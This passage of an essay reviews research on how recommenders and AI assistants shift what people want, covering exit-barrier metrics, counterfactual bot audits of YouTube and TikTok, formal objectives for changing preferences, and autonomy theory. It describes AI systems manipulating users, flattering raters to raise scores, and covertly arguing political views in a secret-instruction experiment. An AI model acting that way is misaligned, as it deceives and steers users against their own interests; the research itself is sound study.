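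Rystrøm applied the measure on a much larger scale, to ask whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. The study used about 51 million book ratings that roughly 15 million people gave between 1998 and 2018. Only about 350,000 of them had given more than 20 ratings, and 50,626 of those had crossed from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. (The paper's results table gives 51,208.) Amazon's books had no relevance scores, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often categories occurred together. A thriller would count as partly horror if books were often listed under both categories.

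The statistical model was

$$\log B_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{years since 1998}+\beta_2\times\log(\text{activity})+u_i+v_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the barrier for user $i$ in category $j$, and activity is the number of ratings the user gave while leaving. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for users and categories whose barriers are generally high or low.

The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.018, so barriers rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years. With 84,806 barriers in the data, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate didn't change when Rystrøm removed eight categories that fitted the model badly. An alternative model suggested growth of about 3% a year, but it fitted too poorly to support a conclusion.

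The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.61, so doubling a user's activity is associated with a barrier about 53% higher. That difference is larger than the one associated with two decades of changes at Amazon. Rystrøm was right to control for activity, but a measure of a recommender shouldn't depend so heavily on how often its users write reviews.

The 43% increase is also small in absolute terms. On the fitted curve, the typical barrier rises from about 3.2 to about 4.5. One five-star rating for a book that fits its category perfectly adds 5, so the whole increase is about a quarter of what a single such rating adds.

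Most users in the analysis had only one barrier, so the trend mainly compares different people in different years. There were also few observations from the early years. Reviewers might also have become more generous, which would raise the sums even without Amazon's recommendations. Rystrøm stresses that the sample contains only very active reviewers, and that Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on what people buy and browse than on ratings, which mostly serve other shoppers. Rystrøm found no "smoking gun" for manipulation, which seems the right reading.

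### Does it measure the system?

In the notation of the feedback loop, barrier-to-exit uses only the user's responses, $c$, and not the recommendations, $a$, or the model, $\Theta$. Someone could therefore calculate it for a reader who chose every book from a library shelf and had never used a recommender.

A barrier of 36 has at least two explanations that fit the same ratings. The user may have wanted to stop watching horror at once, but kept giving in when the service offered it. Or they may have tired of horror gradually while the service offered less of it at exactly the pace they wanted, in which case they met no resistance.

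Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge some of this, calling the measure one possible proxy and saying that a full analysis would have to play out scenarios "in counterfactual worlds". They also suggest showing users their own barriers and letting them adjust the thresholds. That could be useful even if the barriers don't measure anything about the recommender, just as a bank statement can show someone that they have been eating out less. But in that case the measure wouldn't support their other proposal, that a system with a lower average barrier more readily allows its users to change.

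### What an audit would need

Researchers can approximate a counterfactual world with accounts they control. A better version of barrier-to-exit would need at least:

- two accounts with the same history, one of which changes its behaviour at a known moment while the other carries on;
- a third account that never had the interest, to show what an ordinary feed looks like;
- a record of everything the service recommends to each.

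The barrier would then be the number of videos the changed account must get through before its feed matches the third account's and stays matched. An abrupt change would be the easiest case to measure instead of an impossible one. If the feeds still differed after 200 videos, the result would be recorded as "more than 200", so the hardest exits would stay in the data.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came close to this. They had bots watch what real consumers of far-right videos had watched, then switched some to the viewing history of a user with moderate tastes. YouTube's sidebar took about 30 videos to adjust, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its recommendations became moderate on average after about 30 videos,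 but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change. The barrier can therefore differ between recommenders run by the same company. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, so the test can't show whether the passage of time alone helps.

These bots also gave YouTube plenty of evidence about what to show instead. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) similarly found that after a history of conspiracy videos, watching videos that debunked them reduced the misinformation YouTube showed. Someone who wants less of a topic but has no particular replacement in mind may find it harder to leave.

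Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that situation on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account by replaying the data its app had sent to TikTok's servers. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped everything, and 4.75% for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from that of an untrained account. The button worked even though these accounts had watched each video before marking it. But users have to find it in the share menu or by pressing and holding on a video, and a count of videos doesn't include that effort.

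In ten of fifteen further runs, the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did, and in the other five the two worked about equally well. Some accounts went back to watching the topic after skipping 200 videos. Compared with accounts that kept skipping, they received significantly more of it in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but the extra cooking videos would suit someone who had only wanted a break from recipes.

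#### Differences between topics

Barriers also seem to vary by topic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 American users' viewing histories. The reporters compared how often a topic appeared in the 50 videos before and after each video about it. On average, users had to skip 1.3 videos to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, but 2.2 for mental health. TikTok said that the analysis didn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". Real users' histories are more realistic than data from bots, but they don't show which users wanted to see less of a topic. The computer scientist Laura Edelson suggested that people may want mental health videos only some of the time, which might explain why the topic persists.

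Bots allow cleaner comparisons, but these don't always measure exit. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) found that mental health videos made up a share of the feed only 0.91 percentage points lower for TikTok accounts that avoided them than for passive accounts. The gap between accounts that avoided the videos and those that actively engaged with them was 3.18 points. The passive accounts don't represent people with an interest to leave behind, so the smaller gap doesn't show how hard it is to leave one.

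Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, trained accounts on one contested topic and then had them also watch cooking videos for 15 days. Cooking overtook flat-earth videos after about five days, but it never overtook US politics, which filled roughly 60–80% of the feed. The accounts kept watching their original topic, so the experiment measures how easily a new interest displaces an old one. TikTok may treat new accounts differently from accounts people have used for years.

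#### Limits of audits

A feed can change a lot even when the user hasn't. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, sorted videos from donated TikTok histories into 100 groups and found that about four of a user's top five groups changed from one day to the next. Without a comparison account, an audit could easily mistake a day when a topic happened to appear less for an exit from that topic. Masood and colleagues also found that videos shown just after a like were, on average, less similar to the liked video than those shown just before it. An audit that checked only the next few videos might therefore miss a slow effect and conclude that the user's action had none.

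Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly, and that in some set-ups TikTok may not have taken the bots' explicit actions into account. A regulator comparing companies by their barriers to exit would have to keep repeating the tests and check that each platform had registered the bots' actions.

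AI agents may make barrier-to-exit affordable to measure. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays a person with a given character and decides whether to like a tweet, follow its author, read the replies or move on. It judges each tweet separately, with no record of what it did before, so such an agent can't gradually tire of a subject as a person would.

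Bots also change their behavior more easily than people do. A bot instructed to skip betting videos skips every one, so an audit that uses it measures only how quickly the feed adapts. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a few of these videos despite meaning not to, and the feed will adapt to that too.

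## Choosing which preferences to serve when they change

Even a system that noticed every change in a user immediately would have to decide which version of the user to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can obey the earlier Alice or the later one. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to produce the later Alice, for example by soothing her worries about her health because that made her more satisfied.

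### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers usually describe a system's task with a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

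$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

The rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ now covers changes in the person as well as the world, so an action can change the person's cognitive state $\theta$ and, with it, the reward function $R_\theta$ used to score what happens. Each $R_\theta$ can also score events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state, just as a sober man can have an opinion about what he does when drunk.

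In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Conspiracy-theorist Bob and natural Bob score these actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

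The natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has come to believe it, while the conspiracy theorist Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he has stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

They define influence by comparison with an inactive system. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of always doing nothing. Another policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they will pass through:

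$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_0)$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person, even if the influence is an unintended side effect.

The definition works best for a system that has the option of doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

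### Why adding up satisfaction favours influence

A designer might reasonably aim to satisfy people at each moment by the standards they hold then. Under this rule, the first act of influence on Bob scores −100, because he still judges it by his natural preferences. Every later act scores +100, because by then his preferences have changed.

| Steps planned | Total from doing nothing | Total from constant influence |
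|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

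A defender could say that the scores must be wrong, since a man who strongly objects to such a change should score it far below −100. But if the natural Bob can lower his score to block the change, the conspiracy theorist can raise his to make it happen, and neither has a reason to stop.

Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. The total can then favor a choice that every version of the person opposes. Suppose one self gives inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence turns him into a second self, who gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

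A designer also cannot avoid the problem by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world and keeping a single reward function, because someone still has to decide whose evaluation that function uses at each step.

The mathematics may not be enough to determine the right answer. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has more energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the states, scores and transitions has to treat them alike.

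### Seven objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob and for Derek, a character they adapt from Parfit. Bob's results assume that he starts in his natural state and the system plans at least three steps ahead. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, and an AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike life as a poet. In the formulas, $x_t$ stands for what happens at step $t$.

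| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$ | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$ | Convert | Push until the last step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$ | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural shifts | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_0)\,R_\theta(x_t)$ | Leave alone | Push |
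| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$, without influence | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$, one step at a time | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(x_t)$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No total; every self has a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Using real-time reward protects Derek, who would hate being a poet, but does not protect Bob.

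Final reward relies on people's judgements in hindsight, on the grounds that judgement usually improves with time. It ignores every objection made along the way, so it gives the system even more freedom to influence people. Even with a horizon of one step, it favours converting Bob, because in hindsight he would give 100 if converted and 10 if not. For Derek, the best policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he judges the result. Training a chatbot on human ratings can resemble this objective, since raters score an answer after reading it. The chatbot can then get a higher score by persuading the rater, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain flattery in chatbots.

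Initial reward scores a system by the preferences a person starts with, which is meant to remove any reason to change them. It protects the natural Bob. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing them, and to pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it later might not help, because by then Charlie might endorse them again.

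Optimizing for initial reward can also change people, as Derek's case shows. His present self scores a poet's life highly, so the system makes him a poet. Living as a poet changes what he values, even though the system has no incentive to change it, and he then scores every step at −10.

The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the reward functions the person would probably have had without the system. People can grow up and change their minds, and the system adapts. But a system that follows this objective won't help anyone develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It also fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, because it still uses his ambitious preferences as the standard.

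A designer could instead add up real-time satisfaction but rule out any policy that changes how the person would otherwise have developed. In most of the examples, this constraint leaves only inaction. It would also rule out a tutor whose lessons made a bored pupil love physics.

A system with a myopic reward optimizes only for the next step, so it can't plan to benefit later from changing the user. This protects Bob while he still has his natural preferences, but if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

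Privileged reward treats the preferences of one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, as the correct standard. That state might be the one the person would be in with full information and a calm mind. This is fine if the designer chooses the right state, but the designer has to make a choice that the other objectives were meant to avoid. If $\theta^*$ is Derek's ambitious state, the system still makes him a poet, which moves him away from the state it treats as correct.

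### Planning less far ahead, or further

The case for converting Bob depends on looking three steps ahead, so a shorter horizon seems an easy fix, and it does prevent some kinds of influence. A system can't learn in training to carry out a ten-step manipulation if it never plans more than five steps ahead, and it won't accept an early loss if it doesn't count the later gains.

Carroll and colleagues prove a matching result for long horizons in cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and an irreversible change. If the person can get a higher average reward after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward causes the change. A one-off reward of −100, or even −10,000, matters less as the number of steps grows.

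But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks favors it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a system with a horizon long enough to account for the lost trust may also learn that addicted users click more.

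The relationship needn't run in one direction, even for a single kind of influence. In one of their examples, doing nothing scores 1 at every step. Influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps and 9 at the third, then falls by one at each later step.

| Horizon | Doing nothing | Influence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

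It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service picks one video at a time, choosing the one after which it predicts the user will keep watching longest. The prediction covers everything the user watches afterwards, including the service's own later recommendations, so the service is less myopic than it looks. Each time the company retrains the predictor on new data, the service's choices work better as parts of a longer plan. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough and conditions stay stable, this process converges on the policy that maximises watching over the whole session.

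### Giving every self a veto

The eighth objective doesn't add anything up. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect to give a policy. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

A policy passes only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as an inactive system. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. This is why the rule is called ParetoUD. Each self compares outcomes only on its own scale, so the rule never has to trade off one self's score against another's.

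The rule can permit an AI system to influence someone. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system could persuade Taylor to do either. A Taylor who became a cook would rather have been persuaded to cook, and one who became a teacher would rather have been persuaded to teach, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore permits either kind of persuasion, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

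By Bob's natural standards, each step with conspiracy theories scores 110 points less than a step without them, so he vetoes any policy that includes even one such step. The conspiracy theorist he would become would like the policy very much, but that approval can't make up for the veto. For the same reason, the personal trainer can never nudge Diana, although she would be glad of it once she had more energy.

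This will happen often, because a policy that changes people usually has to start with someone who hasn't changed yet and may not want to. Selves that would never exist without the system also get a veto, so a system that could turn Bob into twenty different kinds of person would need the agreement of all twenty.

Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system. That question makes sense for Bob's conspiracy feed, but it is odd for a trainer that Diana might have hired to overrule her when she is tired. Their model cannot directly represent such an arrangement because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not the change from one cognitive state to another. They list this as a limitation.

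### Weighing selves against each other

A veto counts every possible self equally, however remote. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes weighing them instead. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self's beliefs guide the decision, while the utilities are a weighted average across all the selves. The expected utility of an option $a$ is

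$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\,\|\,a)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i^s\,U_i^s(a\,\&\,w_s)$$

Here $P(s\,\|\,a)$ is how likely the present self thinks state $s$ is, supposing they choose $a$. $U_i^s$ is their utility function at time $i$ in state $s$, $w_s$ is the world that goes with $s$, and $\alpha_i^s$ is the weight given to their self at time $i$ in $s$.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, so it would frustrate her now. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and in time she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose her present self gives the police 2 and conservation 8, and her later self would give the police 9 if she joined, or conservation 8 if she didn't. If her present self has weight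 $w$, the police score

$$2w+9(1-w)=9-7w$$

and conservation scores 8. The police win only if $w$ is below 1/7. With equal weights for one present self and one later self, she should choose conservation by 8 to 5.5. But if she gives equal weight to her present self and to one later self for each of the next 30 years, $w$ is 1/31, and she should join the police.

#### What sets the weights

Pettigrew gives three considerations that can guide how much weight each self gets: whether one self has benefited from another's sacrifices, how closely the two are connected psychologically, and how far they share values. Based on the last two, Aneri can give less weight to a future self who is a police officer and thinks very differently from her.

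A past self's sacrifices can be a reason to give weight to what that self wanted, even after the person has abandoned those aims. Pettigrew considers Blandine, who spent her youth preparing to be a musician and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and her schoolwork has now earned her an offer to study physics. Pettigrew argues that she may reasonably give some weight to what her past self wanted, much as a student may consider the wishes of a grandmother who gave up a great deal for her education. Richard Brandt held that past desires like these are irrelevant.

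A system would also have to tell whether someone's values have changed or they are only tempted to act against them, even though the request could be worded the same way in both cases. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is interfering with how Bill acts on them. But he thinks a woman's values have changed if she converts on a trip to the Vatican and then asks for a priest after a car crash on the way home.

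#### Being glad afterwards

Pettigrew argues that when a choice will change someone's preferences, what matters is how much they will like what they get, not whether they will prefer it to the alternative. Suppose one pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes the diner hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. The diner can take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat ice cream. The first option is obviously better, although anyone who chooses it will wish they were eating ice cream. On Pettigrew's view, a company that defends its influence by pointing out that users were glad of it is therefore comparing the wrong things.

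The same reasoning shows that Bob's gladness after he is converted settles little by itself, but it still counts in the average. Suppose his present self scores a life full of conspiracy theories at −100 and his later self scores it at 100, while both score an ordinary life at 10. Converting him then has the higher average if his present self's weight is below 0.45. If his later self scored the conspiracy theorist's life at 1,000, converting him would have the higher average at any weight below 0.9. A system that could produce intense enough satisfaction could therefore override almost any weight given to the person's present values. A scale with a fixed maximum would limit this, though someone would have to justify the scale. Pettigrew was writing for people deciding about their own lives, who can't usually create a more enthusiastic future self at will.

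#### How much guidance the theory gives

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the strictly rational part of Pettigrew's theory requires only that the weights sum to one. In one example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his present values are closer to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to favour her later, more generous self. The theory can allow for that by adding moral merit to the considerations that affect the weights, but it can then accommodate almost any answer, so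 the person still has to work out which self to favour.

Carroll and colleagues see two further difficulties. Someone who sets new weights at every decision may make a plan and then abandon it. And Bob's present scores may already reflect how much he cares about being happy later, in which case the weights would count that concern again.

Giving weight to a person's other selves may nevertheless fix the veto rule in cases like Diana's. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew addresses the worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, his test requires the person to approve both before and after the nudge, and their own veto rule generalises this test. But Pettigrew asks for approval from a self that has already given some weight to the person's other selves. A tired Diana who cares about the Diana with more energy could approve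 the nudge, while Bob could still refuse the conspiracy theories.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how an AI system affects the path of a person's preferences, rather than choose which self to satisfy. The path should stay coherent, informed and free of manipulation, and the person should endorse it on reflection. This approach fits cases such as Charlie's, where the problem is how the chatbot keeps him as he is. It still requires a standard for good paths, including a way to tell whether a change is the person's own.

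### How far AI systems shift what people want

The scores for Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, so they show what an objective would reward, not how easily real people change. Simulated recommenders, such as the one Jiang and colleagues built, have a similar limit. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattering chatbots as real behaviour that fits their theory. But a chatbot that flatters people may only be exploiting a taste for flattery they already had.

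In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot's influence on people who used it for ordinary purposes. They built their own assistant, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

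| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The second row shows support for a payment of $1,500 a month, expressed as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups. By the end, that share had risen to 60%, and basic income had come up in about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

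Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimated that covert argument shifted those who received it by about 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

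The comparison somewhat favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. A side experiment suggests that a hidden slant can work when people discuss the subject at length. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly told it to be positive with some and balanced with others. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

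These results are reassuring about a company that secretly adds one political instruction to a chatbot, but less informative about the incentives Carroll and colleagues describe. The researchers chose the subject and the instructions in advance, whereas a system trained to maximise satisfaction or engagement could settle on whichever changes in its users were easiest to produce and raised its score most. The control group also used a chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of the secret instruction, not the overall effect of using an AI assistant.

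People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the others to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, so a company that tracked only usage would probably have missed their unease.

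## Deciding whether a change is the person's own

Suppose Tom plays the cello in an amateur orchestra and installs an AI companion app that earns more the longer he talks to it. Over a year, the app agrees warmly whenever he complains about rehearsals, changes the subject when he looks forward to a concert, and tells him that evenings at home suit his temperament. Eventually he leaves the orchestra. A friend then shows him how the app makes money and how it steered him, but Tom says he is glad it did. He wants his new life, and he approves of both wanting it and how he came to want it. Many people would still doubt that the change was his own, but it is hard to say exactly why.

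### Tests of ownership

Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if the person identifies with it. Brown quotes his remark that someone who decides to identify with a desire "constitutes himself". The desire's history doesn't matter on this view, so Tom's wish to stay at home is his own, and Frankfurt accepted results like this.

He had some reason to, because nobody chooses most of the causes of their desires. Tom may have taken up the cello only because his mother made him practise, and if outside influence were enough to disqualify a desire, his love of the cello wouldn't be his own either. But under Frankfurt's test, manipulation is more likely to pass when it is more thorough. The change in Tom passes because the app altered both how he spends his evenings and what he thinks of them. If it had altered only how he spends them, he would resemble the unwilling addict and the change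 would fail.

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a test that takes history into account. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The lawyer who chose her career to please her parents might fail this test even if she now enjoyed the work, because she might object to how they had influenced her. Tom knows how the app influenced him and doesn't object.

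Christman anticipated such cases and added that nothing must have impaired the person's ability to reflect, which excludes approval given under hypnosis, for example. If a year of flattery has left Tom unable to think critically about the app, his approval doesn't count. That seems right, but the app might have changed only what he cares about and left him able to reason well from his new values. The condition wouldn't exclude his approval then. An observer could ask instead whether Tom would have accepted the change a year ago. But many religious converts would once have been horrified by their future beliefs, and that doesn't show that anyone manipulated them.

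People also can't object to an influence they haven't noticed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models, which made no recommendations. On average, their value priorities still shifted towards personal concerns, and their favourable ratings of the conversations did not reflect the shift. The shift was temporary and the dilemmas weren't the participants' own, but anyone applying Christman's test to the participants would first have had to tell them about the influence.

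Relational accounts of autonomy add conditions about other people. Laitinen and Sahlgren, for example, require respect from others. They regard money, legal rights and information as preconditions for autonomy, not parts of it. They point out that people who keep hearing that they can't run their own lives may come to believe it. On the philosopher Marina Oshana's stricter account, people aren't autonomous if others control them or if they lack real alternatives, even when they are content with their lives.

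Oshana's conditions have a clear advantage in Tom's case, because his approval isn't enough to meet them if the app produced it. He fails if the app has cut him off from his friends, however happy he is, but he may pass if he still has friends, a job and a cello, and could delete the app tonight. The conditions also seem to exclude a nun who understands her vow of obedience and has never regretted it. She could meet a weaker condition from the philosopher Andrea Westlund, that people must be ready to answer for their commitments when others question them. Tom's friend could test this by asking him what he misses about the orchestra. It would be some evidence that the change was his own if he considered the question seriously, and evidence against if he only repeated the app's phrases.

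### Legitimate value change

The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happens instead of by the person's opinion of the result. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her 2023 workshop paper, argues that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Legitimacy here doesn't depend on whether the new value is good, just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins. Ammann suggests, as a starting point, that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

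Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he hears it, much like Callard's music student. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. A third person watches whatever a recommender suggests and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Ammann considers the concert-goer's change legitimate, the cult member's illegitimate, and the viewer's somewhere in between.

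*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes two risks from AI: it could change people's values illegitimately, and it could prevent legitimate changes. The sequence explains the first risk using "performative power", a company's ability to change the people whose behaviour it predicts. For example, an assistant's predictions would become more accurate if it narrowed someone's tastes until they ordered the same meal every night. But a recommender that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to make people predictable later, and its clickbait may make them less predictable.

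She explains the risk of blocking change with "value collapse", in which an explicit measure replaces the richer value it was meant to capture. Someone who judges their health by a step count may stop noticing that swimming does them more good. Similarly, an assistant that planned Tom's evenings from what he liked at 30 might keep him from discovering what he could have loved at 40. He wouldn't complain, because he would never know what he had missed. Testing only for manipulation wouldn't reveal this problem, because Tom wouldn't have changed.

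It is less obvious that failing to suggest something wrongs anyone. Ammann compares the harm to living in a society that stops people from pursuing new ways of life. A music app that never suggests opera is not much like such a society, but an assistant that chose most of what someone read, heard and did might come close.

Her criterion faces several objections:

- **Being able to stop isn't enough.** Tom could have deleted the app on any day of the year, but it was changing whether he wanted to.
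- **Some acceptable changes can't be stopped halfway.** Parents can't try out having a child for a month, and an antidepressant can change what a patient cares about without any reasoning on the patient's part.
- **Children don't direct their own upbringing.** If every value had to come from a self-determined process, almost nobody's earliest values would be legitimate.
- **Illegitimate changes can be improvements.** Ammann accepts that her view could forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

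Some people also reject her starting point. They think a person's most basic values don't change, or shouldn't, and that what looks like a change of values is usually a change of mind about how to serve them. On this view, Tom may always have wanted contentment and found another way to pursue it. This view makes it easy to call any change superficial, and a designer who accepts it still has to decide whether the app should have influenced how Tom pursued contentment.

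### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran turn some of these ideas into mathematical constraints. They describe a person at time $t$ by a preference state $\theta_t$ and a set of beliefs $b_t$. The preference state has four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. An AI system tries to improve the person's well-being over a trajectory $\tau$, meaning everything that happens up to a final time $T$, using only policies that satisfy the constraints.

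#### Inner conflict

Let $D_{coh}$ measure how much the layers disagree at a given moment. The constraint on their total disagreement is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{coh}(\theta_t,s_t)\leq\varepsilon_{coh}$$

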